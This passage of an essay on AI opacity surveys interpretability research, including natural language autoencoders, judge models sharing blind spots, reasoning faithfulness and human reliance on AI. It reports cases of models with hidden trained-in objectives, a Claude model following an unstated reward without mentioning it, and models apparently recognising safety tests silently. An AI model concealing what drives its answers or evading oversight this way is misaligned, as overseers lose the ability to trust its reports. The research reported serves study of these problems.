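In an example by the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The man is drinking water, but everyone knows whom the speaker means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar point about NLAs. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the text could still describe the activation wrongly.

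The measurements so far support them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one NLA's reconstructor to choose between rival accounts of an activation. It picked the NLA's own account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same account with one claim made false, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed individual claims in the descriptions from another NLA. The reconstruction score was high (0.84, where 0 is chance), but only about 2% of the specific claims made a detectable difference to it. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that matter. But the score stayed high when the descriptions were paraphrased and collapsed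 when their content words were masked, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims about the text stayed substantial and roughly constant during training, though claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training in other models. Bazzani and Mossing saw some measures of usefulness fall while reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true ones near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training.

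A better test is to change the internal state and see what the model does. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers thought the model first represented Texas. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about Texas, the experiment could have shown it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with an NLA. They took a description in which Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

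The descriptions may also not help anyone predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. One model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave other AI systems the original conversations and asked which edits would change the behaviour. Neither oracles, NLAs nor an older method improved the predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

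Despite this result, the tools have some use, because they have helped to expose behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a model with a hidden objective. Auditors with an NLA found the root cause more often than those without one when they could search all of the model's training data or none of it. The NLA didn't help when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, where a simple search often found the documents behind the objective.

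Suppose a company runs an NLA on millions of activations and no person reads the descriptions. The reconstruction score measures how much of each activation the text preserves, but nobody gains process understanding, because nobody knows what the text says. The descriptions could still be useful if another program acts on them, but the evidence for that would have to come from a test like the audit. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) goes further and designs models for an AI reader, leaving open whether people would find them interpretable.

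A person can also read a small sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader to decide which NLA descriptions mentioned that the model was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader could classify the rest, but it isn't evidence that the descriptions were true.

### When one model judges another

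Companies also use language models to judge whether other models' outputs are correct. Without an answer key, the judging model has to rely on its training, so it may accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure of similarity corrects for this:

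similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to account for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. The preference for similar models remained after they controlled for accuracy.

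Using a judge from a different company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal only 40% of the questions both got wrong, instead of the two-thirds it would reveal if their mistakes were random.

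These figures come from models that are now old, including judges from 2024. In both studies, more capable models made more similar mistakes, which suggests that newer models would differ less from one another, although they could differ more.

To see what shared mistakes cost, suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a company's code. The chance that an error gets past both is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. If the checkers are independent, that is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, it is 10% × 60%, or 6%. (This 60% is an assumption, and measures something different from the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.) Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100 and catches 900, and the second divides them like this:

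| | Missed by the second, of the 100 the first missed | Missed by the second, of the 900 the first caught | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| Checkers with shared blind spots | 60 | 40 | 6% |

The second checker misses 100 errors in total in both rows, so its own record looks the same. A company that tested each checker separately and multiplied their miss rates would expect 10 undetected errors but could have 60. To find the actual number, it has to test both checkers on the same known errors and count how many both miss. It could also add a different kind of check. A river gauge isn't trained on the same text as a language model, so it is unlikely to share the model's mistakes.

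### Is a model's stated reasoning faithful?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning is accurate, a person could read it and might not need a second model to interpret the first. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, first with a mark beside one option and then without it. If the answer changes, the mark mattered, and they can check whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this method and found that models often relied on a hint without mentioning it.

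*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that the stated reasoning of models that reason at length is more faithful than that of ordinary models, but not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although that study tested only one kind of hint. *Lie to Me* also notes that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors.

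Hints are easy to test because researchers know what they planted, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what influenced an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a training method that produced a gain of 35 percentage points with hints and only 2 on more general questions. They had more success training each model to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its own behaviour. These models improved on new kinds of prompts and on hints, which they hadn't seen in training. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

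Looking inside a model can reveal influences that its written reasoning leaves out. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. When the researchers changed the activation to represent a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up, so the test shows that such omissions happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

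A description of what a model believes is harder to confirm. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes recognised a safety test without mentioning it. They did so less often, or no more often, when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. They are right that the experiment doesn't distinguish such a state from recognition of a test, though a warning that a test looks artificial would still be useful.

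### Who interprets the interpreter?

Suppose a town council decides that nobody may rely on the flood network until someone has interpreted it. The engineers train a second network to describe the first. The second network is opaque too, so the council's rule requires a third to interpret it, and so on without end. Durán and Jongsma raised the same problem about heat maps, and Šekrst and Geld think that NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a black box and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

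The regress depends on the council's rule. If knowing that a system is reliable is enough to justify relying on it, the engineers can stop at the second network once they have tested its descriptions against known facts. If someone has to understand every interpreter before anyone may use it, adding another opaque network can never help.

One reply is that the chain can end in a checker simple enough for people to understand. Lean's kernel is such a checker for proofs, even when an opaque system wrote them. Dingeto applied a similar idea to descriptions of activations. He trained a small language model so that information about chosen words stayed easy to read from its activations, then checked a verbalizer's claims about them with a *linear probe*, which does little more than compute a weighted sum. The probe ranked a random true claim above a random false one 96% of the time, compared with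 82% on a model without the special training. But someone had to choose the words before training, and the method can't check claims that nobody anticipated.

An experiment can end the regress too. Anyone who doubts an explanation of why a model misread a function can rename the inputs and count the mistakes, without trusting the system that proposed the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. Such experiments work for claims about what a model would do under different conditions. Nobody has a simple checker for the claim that a model believes it is being tested, or an agreed statement of what the checker should look for. So the first reply succeeds only where people can specify what would make a description true and understand that specification themselves.

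The other reply is that a machine can teach a person, who then no longer needs the machine's interpretation. Chess grandmasters, for example, have learned concepts that researchers took from a program. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes conversations in which a language model works out what its user understands and uses this to help her understand the model. A hydrologist might ask why the flood network gives so many warnings during a thaw, say which part of the answer she didn't follow, and get a different example.

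The teacher can be as opaque as the network, because the town can test the hydrologist. If she correctly predicts how the network will respond to 50 new weather patterns, she has learned something true about it. The town would have to compare her with a hydrologist who hadn't had the lesson, since her own knowledge of rivers might explain her success. Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult, because the person's responses are part of the method. They also accept that a conversation may be less complete than a direct inspection, which makes it less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. The test could show that what the hydrologist learned was right, but it couldn't show whether the teacher had left out something important.

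## Does opacity lead people to trust a system too much or too little?

Few people who use an AI system will ever test it on 50 weather patterns. The engineer on duty in the river town has only minutes to decide whether to follow the system's warning or her own view of the river. Experiments have found that people sometimes defer to a machine they can't question, as some critics of opaque systems fear. They have also found that people sometimes ignore good advice, which others expect to happen when people can't see the reasons for it. But opacity explains less of this behaviour than either side assumes.

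*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will serve her well in a risky situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, whether or not she trusts it. An engineer might distrust an alarm and obey it anyway because her manager insists. *Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right.

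### Measuring reliance before and after advice

Most experiments use a method from older research on human advice, in which a person answers a question, sees the advice, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed the person's mind.

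For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the advice. If the engineer expects a flow of 1,500 cubic metres per second, the network forecasts 1,900 and she settles on 1,700, the weight is 200/400, or 0.5. For choices, they use the *switch fraction*, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that these measures describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately.

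That takes two numbers, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates from the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers she kept / cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always defers to the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always knows which answer is right scores 100% on both.

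An experiment has to include some wrong advice to measure both overreliance and underreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a trial in which all the advice was correct. Agreeing with it more often could only improve people's scores, so the trial couldn't detect overreliance.

### What more trust can achieve

Suppose the engineer and the alarm each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about whether the river will flood. She is right 70% of the time, the alarm is right 80%, and their errors are independent.

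| | Alarm right | Alarm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Engineer wrong** | 24 | 6 |

They disagree on 38 questions. If she always picked the right side, she would score 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. Now suppose she can't tell good advice from bad, and simply accepts it in some fixed share of disagreements. Her accuracy is then

70% + share accepted × (80% − 70%)

| Disagreements in which she accepts the advice | Right decisions | Wrong advice she ends up agreeing with | Right advice she ends up rejecting |
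|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 76% | 72% | 12% |
| 80% | 78% | 86% | 6% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Only when the advice is right | 94% | 30% | 0% |

Her decisions improve when she goes from 60% to 80%, although she also accepts more wrong advice. So a rise in overreliance doesn't by itself show that people are worse off. But more trust can't get her past 80%, the score of the alarm alone, because she isn't adding her own judgement.

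In the first row, the engineer ignores the alarm completely but still agrees with 30% of its mistakes, because she makes the same ones herself. Researchers who recorded only her final answers would count those cases as overreliance, so they need her first answer too.

To be right more often than the alarm, she has to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. If she accepts 80% of the right advice she disagrees with, she must reject more than 34% of the wrong advice. This gets harder as systems improve. If the alarm is right 95% of the time, she would be right 95% of the time by always accepting its advice, and only 98.5% of the time by choosing perfectly when to accept it. If she rejected a tenth of the right advice she disagreed with, she would have to reject more than four-fifths of the wrong advice to match the alarm's accuracy.

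### When people can see the whole model

The most direct test of opacity is to give everyone the same predictions but show only some people how the model makes them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were almost always the same.

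People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions better than people who saw an eight-feature black box, so they had gained some process understanding. But they didn't follow the predictions more closely, even though they would have done better if they had. Opacity therefore didn't cause people to underrely on the model for ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people with the black box, even though the formula showed that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which everyone had written down their own estimates before seeing the model. It came back in the fourth, but largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual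 combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. That fits the effect of the message, but the participants were laypeople using one simple model. An estate agent might have noticed the excess bathrooms without help. Although the formula didn't help people who just wanted a price, it helped the researchers find the model's faults. They could see from it that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, so they chose one.

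### Explanations that persuade

Developers more often explain a single output to users than show them the whole model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

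On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which they couldn't have achieved by accepting its advice at random. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

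Book reviews were an exception, because people did about 5% better when the AI was wrong if they saw an explanation. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI get simple reviews wrong and learned to rely on it less. If so, they resisted persuasive explanations because they could easily check the answers.

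Professionals can be misled too. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions used in the study came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. According to *The Hospitalist*, each clinician saw nine cases, and 226 clinicians were in the group given explanations of the predictions and 231 in the group without.

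| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows was small enough to be due to chance, and Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the explanations did not mitigate the biased model's effect. Yet the clinicians had the evidence they needed, because the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

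A clinician who sees a highlight in the wrong place still has to realise what it means, discard the AI's answer and make the diagnosis herself, so the explanation saves her little work. Explanations also don't seem to help much when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction.

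### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task took to do. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

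In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small mazes, where people could easily find the exit by themselves, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seemed to make people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find a clear one.

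The researchers then kept the maze the same and changed the explanation. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people had to trace it onto the maze themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

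These results are hard to explain if people simply trust machines, or trust anything with an explanation attached. But a maze is an unusually favourable case. Following the highlighted route can prove that an exit is right, just as multiplying two factors proves a factorisation, and it requires no knowledge of how the AI searched. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the route an explanation because it shows how the answer follows from the steps. The apartment formula, by contrast, showed people exactly how the model got its price but left them to work out whether the price was reasonable.

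### Do people and AI do better together?

Adding a person to a good system could make it less accurate if people often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Bansal and colleagues found such a drop in accuracy in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people were 51.1% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87.0% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 74.6% accurate. People would get the same score by randomly accepting about 65% of the advice they disagreed with, so the score doesn't show whether they could tell good advice from bad.

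*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Martech Zone wrongly reports that the combination is worse than "either working alone". In the flood example, an engineer who scores 76% with the alarm does better than she would alone but worse than the alarm alone.

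Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task. Someone who is right more often than the system would lower their score by accepting its advice at random, so people who gained from the weaker system must have been able to tell when it was right. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging advice about it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect from AI explanations. MIT Sloan adds that combinations looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions.

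The experiments predate today's strongest models, so their average is a poor guide to any particular tool in 2026. The same arithmetic still applies, though, and systems that outperform their users are now more common.

### Long answers, sources and doubt

Language models explain almost everything, usually in fluent and confident prose. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates were more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

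Users need some sign of which answers to doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues looked for such signs in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with simpler systems. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Both make a mistake easier to find, because a reader can open a source, and can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

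In an earlier experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues had a chatbot begin some of its answers to medical questions with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. But expressions of doubt don't always work. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on how appropriately people relied on it. Expressing doubt can only help if the system is less certain when it is wrong.

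Some interventions simply make people use AI less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. On average, the AI's share of the essay was 20% lower among people who saw the chart. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so it can't have helped people much to spot the biased ones. It may have reminded them to write in their own words, which is useful for an essay about a favourite holiday, but a similar drop in AI use would be a poor result in medical diagnosis.

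Trials with physicians have found both underreliance and overreliance. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that physicians relied on GPT-4 too little, but the prompts they wrote may also have been worse than the careful one the researchers wrote for the model working alone. In a 2025 trial, the same group tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as the model alone.

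In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues put deliberate errors into a language model's recommendations. The 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received only correct recommendations were about 85% accurate, compared with about 73% for those who received errors in three of six cases. Both groups could ignore the model, and general training about AI wasn't enough to protect the physicians from its errors.

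### Why people reject good advice

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for underreliance on computers. Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The model was just as opaque to people who hadn't seen its mistakes, so opacity can't explain the difference.

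Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, compare the two papers and infer that people avoid algorithms when mistakes would be serious, as in university admissions, and welcome them for trivial things like predicting hit songs. This may be part of the answer, but no real admissions decisions depended on Dietvorst's experiments. A more important difference seems to be that Dietvorst's participants became averse after seeing the model's errors, while Logg's had no information about how good the advice was. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a middle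 case by labelling their black-box model a "human expert" for some participants, who could watch its predictions for a dozen apartments. The label made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the model.

Giving people some control can reduce aversion. Dietvorst and his co-authors later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The model is still just as opaque, and the adjustments may make the forecasts a little worse, but allowing them can still be worthwhile if people otherwise wouldn't use the model at all.

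Evidence of accuracy can also make people more willing to choose an AI. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, gave 2,675 Americans imaginary medical cases and asked whether they would choose a human doctor or an AI clinic. About 53% chose the doctor. More people chose the AI when their own physician told them it was proven to be more accurate. They learned about its reliability but not how it worked, and reliabilists would want people to base their choice on reliability.

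Underreliance can also come from overconfidence. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. An engineer who is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time would think she had good reason to overrule an alarm that is right 80% of the time. Explaining the alarm to her wouldn't correct her overestimate of herself, but keeping a record of her own forecasts might.

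### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking whether it was accurate.

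These answers are compatible. Someone may doubt AI in general and still paste its summary into a report because checking it would take an hour. An employer therefore can't learn from a trust survey whether staff are checking anything.

Experiments that measure both people's opinions of a system and their behavior when using it find similar gaps between the two. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed both equally closely. Bansal and colleagues found that 70% of people judging beer reviews called the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But the explanations didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

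Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance but also made people accept less of the right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its software by asking users which version they trusted more could easily choose the wrong one.

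### Opacity or the cost of checking?

If opacity made people trust a system too much or too little, showing them how the system works should help them judge when to rely on it. The apartment experiments tested this most directly, and seeing the formula either made no difference or made people worse at catching a large error. Explanations of single outputs have helped little more in tasks involving beer reviews, brain scans and lung disease.

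The effort needed to check an answer better predicts when people will trust a system too much. Changing the size of the maze, the format of the route or the reward for a right answer changed how often people accepted mistakes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted most of these effects before collecting the data. The effort of checking would also explain why sources help users of language models when explanations alone don't.

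One could object that "cost" is flexible enough to fit any result, because any explanation that fails can be called too hard to check and any that works can be called easy enough. This objection applies somewhat to the clinicians in Jabbour's trial, since nobody measured how much effort they would have needed to notice that the model was biased. It is much weaker for the mazes, where the researchers set how hard checking would be in advance and one of their predictions failed.

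But the effort of checking doesn't explain everything. People who abandon a good model after watching it err aren't saving any effort, and the message about the bathrooms worked mainly by drawing attention to something already on the screen. The evidence is also limited. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed relied on novices, and that seven used a simulated AI. An engineer who has worked with one alarm for ten years may know how it behaves in a way that no participant in a 20-minute study could.

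Opacity can still matter indirectly by making some mistakes harder to find, as the rule about asthma patients would have been in a neural network. But a transparent model can also be hard to check, as the apartment formula was, and an opaque model's answer can be easy to check if it is a route through a maze. If the river town wants its engineer to catch false alarms at night, a camera on the old bridge would probably help her more than a description of the network's memory cells.

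## What is lost when people use results they do not understand?

A camera on the old bridge can show the engineer whether the river is rising tonight, but it can't help her work out what will happen after a developer paves over the upper valley, because that requires knowing why the river floods.

### What an explanation lets people do

For a small stream, hydrologists often estimate the highest flow with a short formula:

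peak flow = share of the rain that runs off × rainfall per hour × area of the valley

Suppose a valley covers 10 square kilometres, 20 millimetres of rain fall in an hour, and 30% of it runs off. Multiplying these figures gives a peak flow of about 17 cubic metres per second. A neural network might give the same number, or a better one, but someone who understands the calculation can do more with it. If the ground freezes and 90% of the rain runs off, she will expect about 50. She also knows that the formula assumes the rain lasts long enough for water from the farthest corner of the valley to reach the stream, so a ten-minute cloudburst will produce a lower peak than the formula gives. She can use the same reasoning to choose a gutter for her roof, and she can teach it to a new colleague in a quarter of an hour.

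Someone who has only the network could enter that the ground is frozen and get a new forecast. But she wouldn't know whether to believe the forecast unless she knew how accurate the network's past forecasts for frozen ground had been.

The philosopher Alison Hills made abilities like these part of what it means to understand why something is so. Beisbart lists them in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). A person who understands can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, infer the result from its cause, and say what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different. The computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot is more concerned with what a whole field would lose. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), he argues that theories people understand allow scientists to find errors, think of new hypotheses by analogy, and connect results from different subjects. He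 doesn't measure these benefits, though the formula for the stream illustrates most of them.

Hearing a correct explanation doesn't by itself give someone these abilities. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, discusses a man who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house because a reliable fire chief told him so. But if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why his house burned down, and he couldn't check whether his next house is safe. Science teachers see the same thing in students who can recite Newton's second law but can't apply it in a test. A reader who believes a language model's explanation but can't use it is in the same position as the homeowner.

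### Is understanding valuable in itself?

If AI systems could one day answer every "what if" question reliably, people would have less practical need to understand the answers. Some philosophers think understanding would still be worth having. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that it is more valuable than knowledge, and that philosophers should study it instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, he holds that understanding something requires grasping how one's beliefs about it fit together. Someone can know that the stream will peak at 17 cubic metres per second without grasping how that fits with her other beliefs about the stream.

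Linda Zagzebski gives a different reason. She thinks people can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without understanding that they do. People who understand something can therefore tell "from the inside" that they have what they were looking for, which gives them a satisfaction that knowledge alone doesn't.

Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig compares understanding of a whole subject with knowledge of a single fact. Knowledge of a whole subject also requires beliefs that fit together, so he hasn't shown that understanding is better than knowledge. J. D. Trout's examples show a more serious problem with Zagzebski's argument. People once thought they could see how black bile caused melancholy, and many have thought they could see how the stars shaped their fortunes. They had the feeling of understanding, but neither causal link exists. If people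 can't tell real understanding from false understanding by how it feels, understanding isn't transparent in Zagzebski's sense.

Neither objection shows that understanding has no value of its own. Mathematicians still wanted to know why the four-colour theorem was true after a computer had helped to prove it, and few of them had a practical use in mind. This is good evidence that some people want understanding for its own sake, but weaker evidence that everyone should. A town that needs a flood alarm has no duty to pay for a theory of how rivers behave as well.

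### Can an opaque model explain the world?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists need not give up understanding when they use opaque models. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

Her first example is a simulation simple enough to run by hand. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. After enough moves, the board was segregated. To learn from the model why real cities are segregated, people need evidence that residents move because too few of their neighbours are like them, and researchers didn't test that until many years later. Knowing which coin moved first, or whether Schelling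 used a computer, wouldn't help anyone understand real cities better.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand which moles need a biopsy and why. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its link to the causes of disease is weaker, because it seems to rely partly on earlier doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites, and its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Its link to that theory is the weakest, because the network picked up on things like grooming and poses. If the networks are equally opaque but people can learn different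 amounts from them, opacity can't explain the difference.

This shows that opacity isn't the only obstacle. But the doctors in the first case already had most of the understanding. They knew from decades of research that didn't involve the network why some moles are dangerous, and Sullivan herself says the network operates against that background.

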